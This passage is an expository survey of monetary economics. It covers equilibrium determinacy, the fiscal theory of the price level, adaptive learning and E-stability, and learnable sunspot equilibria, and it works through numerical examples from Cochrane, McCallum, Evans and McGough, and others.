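To rule out the inflationary episode, the government must make equilibrium impossible at some point along it. Suppose inflation has reached 50% when the government fixes prices. People now expect no inflation, so they will lend at the real rate of 2%. If the central bank still follows its rule, it must set the rate above 70%. The interest rate can't be both, so the path can't occur. Cochrane finds versions of this approach in most of the proposals he reviews. He doubts that anyone expects a government to do this when it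 could abandon the Taylor rule once prices were stable.

Cochrane does find that a promise to return prices at once to their level before the inflation began would work. Prices would have to fall so far that nominal interest rates would be negative just beforehand, and people would hold cash instead of lending, so the inflation could never get that far. Britain made roughly this promise when it returned to gold after wars, but Cochrane doesn't think people expect it of a modern central bank.

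### Government debt and the price level

Cochrane suggests that fiscal policy may determine inflation. Government bonds are repaid in money, so their real value depends on prices. In equilibrium, the real value of the debt must equal the present value of the government's future surpluses, which are taxes minus non-interest spending. If the government owes 100 dollars on its bonds and its future surpluses are worth 50 baskets of goods, a basket must cost 2 dollars. If people then expect surpluses worth only 45 baskets, the price rises to 2.22 dollars.

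The usual New Keynesian model includes this equation but assumes taxes adjust to make it hold at any price level, so the equation doesn't affect prices. If deflation doubles the real value of the debt, for instance, the government doubles the taxes that will repay it. In the fiscal theory of the price level, the government sets surpluses without regard to prices, so prices have to adjust instead. If a basket cost only 1.50, bondholders could buy more than the future surpluses would cover. They would feel richer and try to spend more, which would push prices up to 2.

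The effect of the central bank's rule then depends on fiscal policy, as Eric Leeper showed in 1991.

| | Taxes adjust to the debt | Surpluses don't respond to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Strong response to inflation (φ above 1) | one bounded path | inflation generally explodes |
| Weak response (φ below 1) | many bounded paths | one bounded path |

This answers the objection about exploding paths, because the condition that excludes other price levels concerns real wealth. On this account, news about future taxes and spending, rather than sunspots, moved prices in periods when the central bank responded weakly to inflation. But we can't tell from data on debt, taxes and prices which theory is right. If prices jump and taxes later fall, the government may have adjusted taxes to the new price level, or prices may have jumped because people foresaw the tax cut. Cochrane accepts that the two theories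 are observationally equivalent at this level of generality.

### Sunspots and fading memory

Angeletos and Lian (2022), in *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, obtain a unique bounded equilibrium without relying on a strong interest-rate rule or a fiscal commitment. They point out that consumers in a New Keynesian economy spend more after a sunspot only because they expect the next generation to spend more, and that generation will do so only if it expects the same of the one after it. This chain never ends, and it works only if people in the distant future still know about the sunspot.

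In the standard model, everyone remembers every past signal. Angeletos and Lian instead assume that a small fraction λ of each generation knows only the current shocks, while the rest inherit what someone in the previous generation knew. The share of people who know about a signal k periods later is then (1 − λ)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

In the simplest case they consider, spending today is δ times what people on average expect spending to be tomorrow. Let a(k) be the response of total spending to a signal k periods old. Only those who know about the signal can expect a response to it, so

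a(k) = δ(1 − λ)^k × a(k+1).

When δ = 1.25 and memory is perfect (λ = 0), each response is 0.8 times the one before, so the effect of the signal fades and the sunspot equilibrium is bounded. If λ is 1%, the response is still 0.8 times as large after one period, but as fewer people remember the signal, those who do must expect a larger response from the next generation to justify their own. The required response starts to grow after 23 periods, is larger than at the start by period 46, and is about 800 billion times its initial size by period 100. The only bounded solution is therefore for nobody to respond to the signal.

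The result holds for any nonzero λ, however small, and however weakly the central bank responds to inflation. As in Morris and Shin's currency model, a tiny departure from common knowledge removes all but one equilibrium. But memory has to vanish completely. If more than 80% of every future generation were sure to know about the signal, the sunspot equilibria with δ = 1.25 would survive.

People could also remember a signal indirectly. If a sunspot raised inflation last year, anyone who sees last year's inflation has a record of the sunspot, even if they don't know what caused the inflation. Angeletos and Lian extend their result to cases where people observe past output and inflation, but the extension requires different frictions, such as people immediately forgetting a small part of the economy's fundamentals. They acknowledge that multiple equilibria could return if markets or other institutions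 helped people coordinate well enough, and they don't consider the problem settled.

Their argument doesn't answer Cochrane's objection, because it still assumes that paths stay bounded. The central bank no longer has to threaten ever higher interest rates, but it must convince people that it will keep inflation within some limits. The argument also applies only near a given steady state, so it leaves open whether an economy ends up at its inflation target or in deflation with interest rates at zero.

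## Adaptive learning and expectational stability

A selection rule such as boundedness picks out a path without explaining how people come to expect it. Economists who study adaptive learning specify how people forecast from past data, work out what the economy does when everyone forecasts this way, and check whether the forecasts approach those of a rational expectations equilibrium. Evans and McGough defend this approach with a "cognitive consistency principle", which holds that people in a model should be about as smart as economists. Economists don't know the true model of the economy, so they fit equations to data and refit them when new data arrive.

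### Estimating the price of a crop

Suppose the price in the farm market also depends on the cost of fertiliser, w, which farmers know when they plant:

price = a + b × expected price + cw + weather.

Farmers understand that price and fertiliser cost are related by a straight line, but they don't know the line. Their perceived law of motion, the forecasting rule they believe describes the market, is

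price = θ₀ + θ₁w + unpredictable error.

Each year goes as follows.

1. Farmers estimate θ₀ and θ₁ from past prices and costs.
2. They observe this year's w and forecast a price of θ₀ + θ₁w.
3. They plant accordingly, and their harvest and the weather determine the actual price.
4. They add the new price to their records and estimate θ₀ and θ₁ again.

The farmers are estimating something that their own estimates affect. If they all forecast θ₀ + θ₁w, the market equation gives a price of (a + bθ₀) + (c + bθ₁)w plus weather. The function from the coefficients people believe in to the coefficients that then hold is the T-map, here

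T(θ₀, θ₁) = (a + bθ₀, c + bθ₁).

This feedback map applies to forecasting rules rather than single forecasts. Its fixed point, (a/(1 − b), c/(1 − b)), is the rational expectations equilibrium.

The usual assumption is that farmers estimate by least squares, choosing the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors on past data. If fertiliser doesn't matter, the least-squares forecast is simply the average of past prices. Farmers can update an average without going back to the old records:

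θ(t) = θ(t−1) + (1/t)[p(t) − θ(t−1)],

where p(t) is the latest price and t is the number of prices on record. The factor 1/t is the gain, the weight on the newest observation, and it decreases as the record grows. (People who suspect that the economy keeps changing may prefer a constant gain.) With fertiliser in the equation, the update is called recursive least squares:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + (1/t)R(t)⁻¹x(t)[p(t) − forecast]

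R(t) = R(t−1) + (1/t)[x(t)x(t)′ − R(t−1)].

Here x(t) contains the number 1 and the fertiliser cost, and R(t) is a running average of their squares and products. Dividing by R(t) scales the correction to the usual size of the cost, so the units don't affect the forecast.

Averaging can work in a market where expecting last year's price fails badly. Let price = 16 − 3 × expected price, which has its equilibrium at 4, and suppose the only price on record is 5. Leaving out the weather, the two methods give:

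| Year | Forecast: last price | Price | Forecast: average of past prices | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | −23 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 4 | −23 | 85 | 4 | 4 |

A real market would reach some limit before the price turned negative. When farmers use the average of past prices as their forecast, the t-th price multiplies their forecast error by 1 − (1 − b)/t, which is 1 − 4/t in this market. The factor is −1 for the second price, −1/3 for the third and 0 for the fourth. It reaches exactly 0 only because 1 − b is a whole number here. After the fourth price, the factor is between 0 and 1, so farmers no longer overshoot.

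For any b below 1, however negative, the factor eventually lies between 0 and 1. If b is above 1, the factor is always greater than 1 and the error grows. Margaret Bray and Eugene Savin proved in 1986 that if b is below 1, least-squares forecasts in this market converge to the equilibrium with probability one, even with weather shocks. Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent later showed that the probability of convergence is zero if b is above 1.

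### From noisy estimates to a differential equation

The same condition comes from a simple equation that also works in models too complicated for a direct proof. When farmers use an average, the price is T(θ) plus weather, so their forecast changes each year by

(1/t)[T(θ) − θ + weather].

After a thousand years of data, the gain is so small that the forecast barely moves over the next fifty. Good and bad weather largely cancel out over those fifty years, which leaves T(θ) − θ as the direction of movement. If we measure time with a clock τ that advances by 1/t at each observation, the forecast approximately follows

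dθ/dτ = T(θ) − θ.

An equilibrium is expectationally stable, or E-stable, if beliefs that start close enough to it converge to it under this equation. With one coefficient, this requires the slope of T at the equilibrium to be below 1. With several, the eigenvalues of T's matrix of slopes (growth factors, like the roots in the determinacy test) must all have real parts below 1. Convergence under repeated forecasting requires the eigenvalues to be less than 1 in size, which is stricter because it also excludes numbers like −3.

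Stochastic approximation replaces a noisy recursive estimate with a differential equation. It requires the gains to add up to infinity, so that beliefs can move any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The gain 1/t meets both requirements. The T-map must also be smooth, and the variables people observe must have stable long-run averages. In recursive least squares, R(t) then converges to its long-run value and drops out of the stability condition. Economists often compute E-stability without checking every technical assumption, and Evans and McGough (2023), in *Social learning and expectational stability*, say that no important counterexamples are known for least squares and closely related methods.

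Learning can be slow because the clock advances only about as much between the 1,000th and 2,000th observations as between the 10th and 20th. In a linear model, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to t raised to the power −(1 − b). With b = 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. In Hommes's positive-feedback market, where b = 20/21, it takes about two million times as much. In that same market, people who expected the last price to repeat would come within 1 of the equilibrium in 62 rounds, so a learning method that converges in more markets can be far slower in a particular one.

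Instability can be slow too. With b = 1.5, an initial error of 1 grows to only about 7.5 under averaging by the time 100 prices are on record. Evans and McGough found a more extreme case in social learning, where people experiment with forecasts and copy those that would have done better over all past data. Earlier simulations by Jasmina Arifovic, James Bullard and Olena Kostyshyna had suggested that people could learn an equilibrium this way even though it was not E-stable. Evans and McGough show for a simple model that E-stability still determines the long-run outcome, but beliefs can leave an unstable equilibrium so slowly that even very long simulations don't reveal it. An economy could therefore stay near an unlearnable equilibrium for any length of time that matters in practice.

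### Learning with three equilibria

Suppose Heitzig's oracle advises a long series of similar startups and announces the success rate so far. The perceived law of motion is then a single number, and the T-map is the feedback map g. This map has three fixed points, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Its slope is above 1 only at 0.8, so 0.1 and 0.9 are E-stable and 0.8 is not. Whenever a map has alternating crossings like these, its lowest and highest equilibria are E-stable.

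Early luck may determine which of the two the oracle approaches. Suppose six of the first seven startups succeed, so the oracle announces 0.86. The next startup has about a 14% chance of failing, and if it does, the announcement falls to 0.75. That is below 0.8, so on average later announcements drift towards 0.1, though further luck could bring them back up. After 700 startups, a single failure would barely change the announcement.

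E-stability concerns only beliefs near an equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that beliefs stay there. Proofs of certain convergence in such cases usually add a "projection facility", a rule that discards any estimate outside a chosen region around the equilibrium. This is harmless if people have good reason to rule out the other equilibria. Otherwise it assumes that beliefs stay near the equilibrium, which is uncertain in the startup example.

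### Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning

Farmers might instead work out the equilibrium before they plant. In 1992 Roger Guesnerie proposed testing whether they could, and called such reasoning eduction, which Woodford contrasts with induction from observed outcomes. Suppose three things are common knowledge: how the market works, that farmers are rational, and that the price will be between 3 and 5. In the original market, where b = −0.5, forecasts between 3 and 5 lead to prices between 3.5 and 4.5. Every farmer can calculate this, so none will forecast a price outside the narrower range. The price must then be between 3.75 and 4.25, and repeating the reasoning eventually rules out every price except 4.

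With b = −3, forecasts between 3 and 5 could lead to any price from 1 to 7, so the reasoning rules nothing out. An equilibrium is eductively stable if such reasoning eliminates every other outcome, which here requires b to be between −1 and 1. Evans (2021), in *Theories of Learning and Economic Policy*, concludes that even "hyper-rational" people may fail to coordinate on a rational expectations equilibrium. With b = −3, farmers who just average past prices succeed where hyper-rational farmers fail, because averaging changes their forecasts a little at a time.

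Level-k reasoning, which Rosemarie Nagel introduced in 1995, requires less of people. A level-0 farmer expects last year's price, say 8. A level-1 farmer assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and, with b = −0.5, expects 2. A level-2 farmer assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and expects 5. At higher levels, expectations approach the equilibrium price, which is 4 in this example, if b is between −1 and 1, and move away from it if b is outside that range. The theory assumes that people stop after a few steps, whether or not they have reached the equilibrium, and predicts the resulting price.

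Mariana García-Schmidt and Michael Woodford make this kind of reasoning gradual in their "reflective equilibrium". People start with a simple expectation. As they think longer, they move it steadily towards the forecast that would be correct given the average expectation at that stage of reflection, and they stop after a finite amount of thought. This process follows the E-stability equation, with τ measuring thought instead of data. Even with b = −3, people who start by expecting 8 expect about 4.54 when τ is 0.5, whereas a level-1 farmer in that market would expect −8.

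The contraction condition for retraining a predictive model also differs from E-stability. Retraining on only the latest batch of data is like expecting last year's price. In the two-type example of Perdomo and colleagues, each such retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by ε. If people reacted against predictions strongly enough to make ε equal to −3, each retraining would overshoot the stable model by more than the last. Refitting the model each time to all the batches so far, weighted equally, would still bring it back to the stable model from nearby. But a contraction guarantees a single stable model and convergence from every starting point, while E-stability guarantees neither, as the startup example shows with its two E-stable forecasts.

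### Determinate and learnable equilibria

In the simplest forward-looking model, x(t) = βE[x(t+1)], determinacy also differs from learnability. If people forecast x(t+1) using their estimate θ of its average, today's value is βθ, so the steady state is learnable if β is below 1. The model is determinate only if β is between −1 and 1. It therefore has many bounded equilibria both when β = −2 and when β = 2, but people can learn the steady state only when β = −2.

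In Cochrane's one-equation model of inflation, β, the coefficient on expected inflation, is 1/φ. With φ = 1.5, inflation is 1% today if people expect 1.5% next period, and under rational expectations it then grows without bound. But people who forecast from average past inflation see 1% when they expected 1.5%, so they lower their forecast, and inflation returns to zero. Learning therefore gives a reason to select the zero-inflation path, which economists otherwise select by requiring inflation to stay bounded.

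To learn the explosive path, people would need a rule under which inflation is θ times its previous value. If they forecast before seeing this period's inflation, they expect next period's to be θ² times last period's, which makes T(θ) = θ²/φ. The fixed points are 0 and φ, where the slope of T is 0 and 2 respectively. The explosive path corresponds to φ, so it isn't learnable in this way. This partly answers Cochrane's objection that nothing rules out hyperinflation, but only if people learn like this.

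Bullard and Mitra (2002), in *Learning about monetary policy rules*, tested both properties in the New Keynesian model. For a bank that responds to current inflation and output, the two coincide, and both hold exactly when the bank meets the previous section's version of the Taylor principle. For other rules they can differ. Evans and Honkapohja (2008), in *Expectations, Learning, and Monetary Policy*, summarise the results for banks that raise their rate by more than any rise in inflation (φπ above 1):

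| The bank responds to | Small response to output | Large response to output |
|---|---|---|
| current values | determinate and learnable | determinate and learnable |
| last period's values | determinate and learnable | no bounded path |
| forecasts of next period | determinate and learnable | indeterminate, but people can learn the equilibrium without sunspots |

The bottom right case resembles the model with β = −2. An example uses the earlier values β = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and σ = 1, with a bank that responds to forecasts with φπ = 1.5 and φy = 3. If people expect output to be one point higher next period, they want to spend one point more today, but the bank raises its rate by three points, so output falls by two. The eigenvalues are 0.97 and −2.03. The model is indeterminate because one eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, but people can learn the ordinary equilibrium because both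 are below 1.

Bullard and Mitra conclude that a central bank should respond strongly to inflation and only a little to anything else. *Determinacy, Learnability, and Monetary Policy Inertia* (2004) adds that making today's interest rate depend on the previous one helps with both determinacy and learnability. With such inertia, a modest first increase commits the bank to further increases, and the Taylor principle applies to the cumulative rise. They suggest that this may be one reason why central banks usually change rates in small steps.

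### What people know when they forecast

A determinate equilibrium can also be unlearnable. Suppose β, κ and σ are unchanged, but the bank ignores inflation and sets its rate at three times last period's output. The roots are 0.98, −1.28 and 2.42. The model is determinate because it has two unstable roots and two variables that are free to jump, current output and inflation. But a permanent one-point rise in inflation comes with only 0.1 points of extra output, so the bank raises its rate by 0.3 points. If people start to overestimate average inflation, the real interest rate falls, spending rises and inflation exceeds even their mistaken estimate. One eigenvalue of the T-map is about 5.8, far above the stability limit of 1.

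This calculation assumes that people forecast before they see the current period's output and inflation. McCallum (2006), in *E-Stability vis-a-vis Determinacy Results*, proved that if they can use current values when they forecast, every determinate equilibrium is E-stable. The result covers linear models with any number of leads and lags, apart from some degenerate cases, so the equilibrium in this example would be learnable if people had that information. An E-stable equilibrium need not be determinate, however, as the model with β = −2 shows.

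The theorem's usefulness depends on what people can observe. In the farm market, there is exactly one equilibrium whenever b is not 1, yet farmers can't learn it if b is above 1. McCallum points out that this doesn't contradict his theorem, because the usual calculation excludes the current price from farmers' information. If they could use the current price, the equilibrium would pass his test for any b. He also argues that the information people use to learn is separate from the date of the expectations in the model. He may be right in general, but farmers have to plant before they know the price, so the relevant condition for them seems to be that b is below 1. *When Does Determinacy Imply Expectational Stability?* reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of monetary models, where determinacy and learnability are no longer equivalent when information is delayed.

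### An optimal policy that prevents its own success

A central bank can cause this problem by assuming rational expectations when it derives its policy. A bank that wants the best compromise between stable inflation and stable output can solve the model for the best equilibrium, calculate the interest rate in that equilibrium as a function of the economy's shocks and past output, and adopt the formula as its rule. If people have rational expectations, this rule is consistent with the best equilibrium. Evans and Honkapohja show that people who learn by least squares never reach that equilibrium, even where it is determinate.

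This is because the formula does not respond to mistaken expectations. With κ = 0.1, σ = 1 and β = 0.99, if people expect inflation to be one point too high and the interest rate stays the same, inflation rises by 1.09 points. It rises partly because firms raise their prices in anticipation and partly because households spend more when the real interest rate falls. People's forecast then appears to have been too low, because inflation exceeded it.

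Evans and Honkapohja's remedy is to derive the rule without assuming rational expectations. The bank takes people's actual forecasts as given and sets the interest rate that produces the best available combination of inflation and output. If it gives output a weight of 0.1 relative to inflation, it raises the rate by 1.9 points for each extra point of expected inflation. A forecast that is one point too high then raises inflation by only 0.9 points, so people gradually correct it. Both rules are consistent with the same optimal equilibrium, but people can learn it only under this one.

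The bank does need to know what people expect. Small random errors in survey data do little harm, and if the surveys are poor, the bank can make its own forecasts by the methods it thinks people use. It can also estimate κ and σ as it goes along. A greater difficulty is that the right formula depends on how households and firms turn forecasts into decisions. (The original rule isn't hopeless in every version of the model either. If people can use current output and inflation in their forecasts, they can learn the equilibrium for some parameter values.)

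Learning can even reverse the predicted effect of a policy. Some economists argue that a central bank with inflation below target should raise its interest rate and hold it there, because in the long run inflation equals the nominal rate minus the real rate. Evans tests this in a simple New Keynesian model. With a slope of 0.1 between output and inflation, suppose the real rate is 2%, the bank fixes the nominal rate at 4%, and people expect zero inflation. The model's equation is

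inflation = −0.2 + 1.1 × expected inflation.

Under rational expectations, inflation can start at zero and rise towards 2%, because expecting 0.18% next period produces 0% now, and a higher forecast for the following period supports each later step in the same way. If people instead learn from past inflation and initially forecast zero, inflation is −0.2%, so they lower their forecast and inflation falls further. The coefficient of 1.1 on expected inflation makes the 2% equilibrium unlearnable.

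### Who is doing the learning

These results depend on assumptions about how people make decisions. In Bullard and Mitra's model, households and firms base their decisions only on forecasts for the next period. In Preston's *Learning about Monetary Policy Rules when Long-Horizon Expectations Matter*, people plan over many periods, so their actions depend on forecasts of the distant future. He finds that people can still learn the equilibrium under a Taylor rule that satisfies the Taylor principle, which suggests that the main advice doesn't depend on short horizons.

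McCallum defends learnability as a minimum requirement for a believable equilibrium. Least-squares learners have an easy task, because they estimate the right equation with a suitable method and collect ever more data on an economy whose structure never changes. If even they can't find an equilibrium, he argues, it is very unlikely to occur in practice.

Other kinds of learners may succeed where least squares fails, which is a difficulty for this argument. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (Chen, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a neural network represents a household that initially knows nothing about the economy. It chooses how much to consume, work and hold in money, and adjusts its behaviour according to the utility it receives. When monetary and fiscal policy were both active or both passive in Leeper's sense, the network could learn the equilibria but adaptive learners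 could not. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network learning from the whole model, whereas the usual analysis of adaptive learning uses a linear approximation near a steady state. However, a single household represents everyone in their model, so the experiment doesn't test whether many separate learners would arrive at the same equilibrium.

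## Which sunspots can be learned, and how far learnability selects

Woodford's *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (1990) shows that least-squares learners in Azariadis's overlapping-generations economy can arrive at sunspot equilibria as well as ordinary ones. The learners estimate how outcomes differ between the states of a signal and update their estimates as data arrive. Under conditions Woodford derives, the economy converges to a sunspot equilibrium even if people initially believe that the signal makes almost no difference.

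A curved version of the earlier two-state model shows how such a small suspicion can grow. Suppose today's value is the average that people expect of F(x) tomorrow, where F(x) = −2.4x + 0.4x³. One steady state is x = 0. Everyone watches a signal that is either A or B and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.25. If people believe that x is c on A days and −c on B days, its actual value on an A day is

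0.25F(c) + 0.75F(−c) = 1.2c − 0.2c³,

and on a B day it is minus that. If people believe c is 0.1, the actual value is about 0.12, so they raise their estimate. If they believe 0.5, it is 0.575. The estimates stop rising at 1, where belief and outcome agree. People who start at 1.2 see only 1.09 and lower their estimate. And if they overestimate x by 0.1 on both kinds of day, both actual values fall by about 0.12, which corrects the mistake.

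Evans and Honkapohja (2002), in *Existence of Adaptively Stable Sunspot Equilibria near an Indeterminate Steady State*, proved that learnable sunspot equilibria of this kind exist near a steady state whenever the slope of F there is below −1. Sunspots also exist when the slope is above 1, but then a mistake that is the same in both states shifts outcomes by more than the mistake itself, so learning makes it grow. In the linear model with β = 2, for example, overestimating both values by 0.1 raises both outcomes by 0.2.

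### One equilibrium, several forecasting rules

In the linear model with β = −2, the series that switches between 1 and −1 also fits the autoregressive form, in which each value is −0.5 times the last one plus an unpredictable term. *Expectational Stability of Stationary Sunspot Equilibria in a Forward-looking Linear Model* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2002) reports that people can learn the equilibrium if they forecast from the two-state signal, but not if they use the autoregressive form.

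The autoregressive form fails because people have to estimate how much of the last value carries over. If they believe the share is b, they expect tomorrow's value to be b² times yesterday's, and the model turns this into a true share of −2b². The equilibrium share is −0.5. People who believe it is −0.6 make it −0.72, so their error more than doubles. (The same calculation made explosive inflation unlearnable in the previous section.)

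Evans and McGough found that people can learn these autoregressive equilibria after all if they treat the persistence as a property of an outside signal. The signal, η, equals −0.5 times its last value plus the surprise. People know how η behaves and estimate only a and c in x = a + cη, which Evans and McGough call the common-factor form.

| What people forecast from | What they believe | What is then true | Learnable when β = −2? |
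|---|---|---|---|
| the two-state signal | average m, gap d between the states | average −2m, gap d | yes |
| the last value and the surprise | a share b carries over | a share −2b² carries over | no |
| the signal η | x = a + cη | x = −2a + cη | yes |

The model exactly reproduces the values people believe for the gap d and the coefficient c, so learning doesn't push them up or down. The size of the fluctuations therefore depends on people's initial estimates and on what happened while those estimates settled. Evans and McGough also show that the common-factor form works for every sunspot equilibrium of this model if β is below −1, whether the signal takes two values or a continuum.

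In equilibrium, all three rules forecast equally well, so past data give people no reason to prefer one. Whether they can learn the equilibrium depends on whether they attribute the persistence of x to an outside signal or to x itself. A forecaster who has only the past values of x would naturally attribute it to x itself.

In a curved model, the signal doesn't have to switch at exactly the resonant rate. In the example above, the resonant probability of staying in the same state is about 0.29, but any probability between about 0.11 and 0.29 gives a learnable equilibrium, with wider swings at lower probabilities. Signals with a continuum of values are harder to analyze, because even economists have no general way to write down the exact sunspot equilibria of a curved model, and it is unclear what rule people would use. In the "near-rational" equilibria of Evans and McGough, people use the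 best linear rule. They can learn these equilibria if the straight-line version of the model is indeterminate and they can learn the model's steady state. If shocks are small, people would need skill and a great deal of data to notice that a better rule exists.

### Sunspots in business-cycle models

Roger Farmer and Jang-Ting Guo published a model in 1994 in which sunspots drive booms and recessions. Its successors matched some features of the data that models driven by changes in technology struggle to explain. But researchers repeatedly found in numerical tests that people couldn't learn the sunspot equilibria in these models. Duffy and Xiao (2005) proved this for three of the models, including Farmer and Guo's, in *Instability of Sunspot Equilibria in Real Business Cycle Models Under Adaptive Learning*.

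All three models reduce to two equations, one for capital and one for consumption. For sunspot equilibria to exist and be learnable, consumption today must fall when people expect to consume more tomorrow, and more capital today must lead to less capital tomorrow even if consumption stays the same. The models' assumptions about households and firms rule out coefficients that meet these conditions, though such coefficients are easy to choose if those assumptions are ignored. Duffy and Xiao find that writing the sunspot solutions in common-factor form doesn't make them learnable.

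Even learnable sunspots may produce fluctuations unlike those in the data. When β is below −1, the correlation between one value and the next is 1/β, so x tends to change sign every period, whereas inflation and output usually persist. The New Keynesian example with a weak response to inflation (φπ = 0.8) did have persistent sunspot inflation, but its T-map has an eigenvalue of about 1.11, so least-squares learners would move away from that equilibrium. In the example where the bank responded too strongly to output forecasts, the eigenvalues were 0.97 and −2.03, so people could learn a sunspot equilibrium, using a signal with a correlation of about −0.49 between one period and the next. The basic model therefore gives little support to the idea that learnable sunspots drove the inflation of the 1970s.

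### Sunspots where the rational equilibrium is unique

Branch, McGough and Zhu (2022), in *Statistical sunspots*, obtain persistent sunspots in models that are determinate. They assume that people can't see one of the shocks that move the economy and that they forecast with a short rule that leaves it out. The sunspots arise in a restricted-perceptions equilibrium, where people use the best rule of the limited kind they consider, given the data that their own use of it produces.

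An example with numbers that fit their model shows how this lets a sunspot in. Let

y(t) = 0.95E[y(t+1)] + z(t),

where half of the hidden shock z carries over from each period to the next. People forecast from the last value of y and from an irrelevant signal, half of which also carries over. If they ignore the signal at first, they find that about 95% of y carries over. This is far more than the persistence of z, because their own forecasts add to it.

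Suppose people come to think that one unit of the signal adds a small amount d to y. They then expect it to add about 1.45d next period, of which 0.95d comes through the persistence of y and 0.5d through the persistence of the signal. That expectation raises y today by about 1.38d, and a regression would attribute about 1.27d of the rise to the signal. The signal then seems to matter more than they thought, so they respond to it more. If they could see z, they would know that the signal's effect lasts only as long as the signal does. Then y would rise by only 0.475d, and people would learn to ignore the signal.

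Branch and colleagues show that such a model has at most three restricted-perceptions equilibria: one without sunspots and two mirror-image equilibria with them. If the feedback from expectations is weak enough, only the equilibrium without sunspots exists, and people can learn it. When the sunspot equilibria exist, they are often learnable while the one without sunspots is not. They are less volatile than the equilibrium without sunspots, though more volatile than the rational-expectations equilibrium, so a central bank may want people to coordinate on a sunspot.

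These equilibria last only if people keep using a short forecasting rule. If their regressions included enough past values of y, they would recover the rational expectations equilibrium. But forecasters with limited data have good statistical reasons to keep their rules short.

### Learnability as a selection rule

McCallum (2012), in *Determinacy, Learnability, Plausibility, and the Role of Money in New Keynesian Models*, defends learnability as a requirement about information. Economists already accept that people can't know future shocks. McCallum adds that people can learn the coefficients of the economy's laws of motion only from past data, not by "introspection, magic, or divine revelation". An equilibrium that nobody could learn is therefore infeasible, much like spending beyond one's budget.

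The common-factor result weakens his other argument, that an equilibrium is implausible if least-squares learners can't find it, because their task is so easy. People who use the autoregressive form have a correct equation for the equilibrium but fail to learn it, while people who use a different correct equation succeed. To dismiss an equilibrium as unlearnable, one would have to test every forecasting rule that people might reasonably use.

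The usual test also assumes that people already have nearly the right beliefs. Ascari and colleagues, for example, study economies whose interest rates sometimes hit zero. They test whether people can learn an equilibrium by assuming beliefs so close to it that rates hit zero in exactly the same circumstances as in that equilibrium. The test shows whether people would stay at the equilibrium, but not whether they would reach it from a different one.

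More than one equilibrium may be learnable, as in Heitzig's startup example. In the linear model with β = −2, people who watch a suitable signal can learn fluctuations of any size, so there is a continuum of learnable equilibria. Which of them people reach then depends on history.

A model may also have no learnable equilibrium. In the farm market, the only equilibrium is unlearnable if b is above 1. Bullard (1991), in *Learning Equilibria*, proved that least-squares learning in a standard overlapping-generations model can lead to complicated paths, including periodic ones. In such cases, the prediction has to come from the learning process itself.

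Unlimited data and a correct model don't guarantee learning either. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) considers a central bank that knows the form of the relation between its policy and the economy but not the size of the effect. The bank always does what seems best for the current period and never experiments. The paper shows that the bank almost surely fails to learn this size, because caution keeps its policy close to the past average. McCallum's learners don't face this problem because they only observe the economy.

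### What people can observe

The sharpest dispute about learnability concerns the one-equation model of inflation. In the earlier example, the central bank sets its interest rate at r + 1.5π + x. Here x is everything else that affects its decision, and 80% of x carries over each period. The bounded solution is π = −x/0.7. In an earlier paper, McCallum showed that people can learn this solution by regressing inflation on x but can't learn the exploding solutions.

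In *Can learnability save new-Keynesian models?*, Cochrane (2009) objects that people can't see x. They could work it out from the interest rate if they knew that the bank's response to inflation was 1.5, but in the bounded equilibrium, as shown earlier, a regression of interest rates on inflation gives 0.8. On an exploding path, inflation soon dwarfs x, and anyone who compares successive inflation rates will find the 1.5. Cochrane concludes that people can learn the exploding solutions but not the bounded one, the reverse of McCallum's view.

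Cochrane uses "learn" here in a weaker sense than E-stability. He shows that one person could discover the coefficients if the economy were already on an exploding path. E-stability concerns whether an economy full of learners would converge to such a path, and he says he doesn't know whether it would.

Evans and McGough (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection, Observability and Backward-stable Solutions*, answer that question for people who can't see x and forecast only from past inflation. Suppose lenders believe that a share b of inflation carries over, so they require an interest rate of r + bπ. The bank sets r + 1.5π + x. The two rates are equal only if

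π = −x/(1.5 − b).

Inflation is then proportional to x, so 80% of it carries over to the next period whatever b the lenders started with, as long as b was below 1.5. The lenders can discover the 0.8 without knowing x or the bank's response. Once they use it, inflation becomes −x/0.7, the bounded solution.

Evans and McGough prove that people can still learn this solution however many past inflation rates they include in their rule, provided the feedback from expectations is below 1, and here it is 1/1.5. People never learn the exploding solution if they use three or more past rates.

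Cochrane had anticipated part of this reply. He argues that knowing the 0.8 isn't enough, because the same forecasts would be consistent with any inflation rate if the bank's response were also 0.8 and x were zero. For the bounded equilibrium to be the only one, he says, people must know that all other paths explode. McCallum thinks they need only the law of motion they use to forecast, and he rejects each of Cochrane's objections as incorrect or inapplicable.

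The example supports McCallum on this point. The bank's actual response determines inflation today, even if the lenders don't know what that response is. But this result depends on lenders extrapolating from the past. If people had rational expectations from the start, as in Cochrane's model, the exploding paths would still be equilibria. Evans and McGough accept this, and think Cochrane's worries come largely from assuming rational expectations when they should be the result of learning.

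Cochrane also doubts that a central bank could hold inflation in place by threatening to move the economy to an "unlearnable" equilibrium, because the threat would hardly worry investors. Under adaptive learning the bank makes no such threat, so this objection does not apply. He then asks how a market settles when people revise their forecasts using the same inflation rate that those forecasts help determine. This question about timing is harder to dismiss.

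### Neural-network learners and survey evidence

Most of these results concern people who forecast with linear rules estimated near a steady state. In *The Unattractiveness of Indeterminate Dynamic Equilibria*, Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison (2021) let people forecast with neural networks in a nonlinear New Keynesian model. The central bank responds weakly to inflation when it is near zero and strongly when it is far from zero. The model has three steady states, where inflation and output both equal −2, 0 or 2. The middle one is indeterminate, meaning that a continuum of paths would lead to it if people had perfect foresight.

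The networks learned to forecast with only unpredictable errors, so the result has the properties of a rational expectations equilibrium. The economy moves away from the middle steady state and stays near one of the outer ones until a run of large shocks moves it to the other. Agents who used least squares with squared and cubed terms produced nearly the same behaviour, but with small predictable errors.

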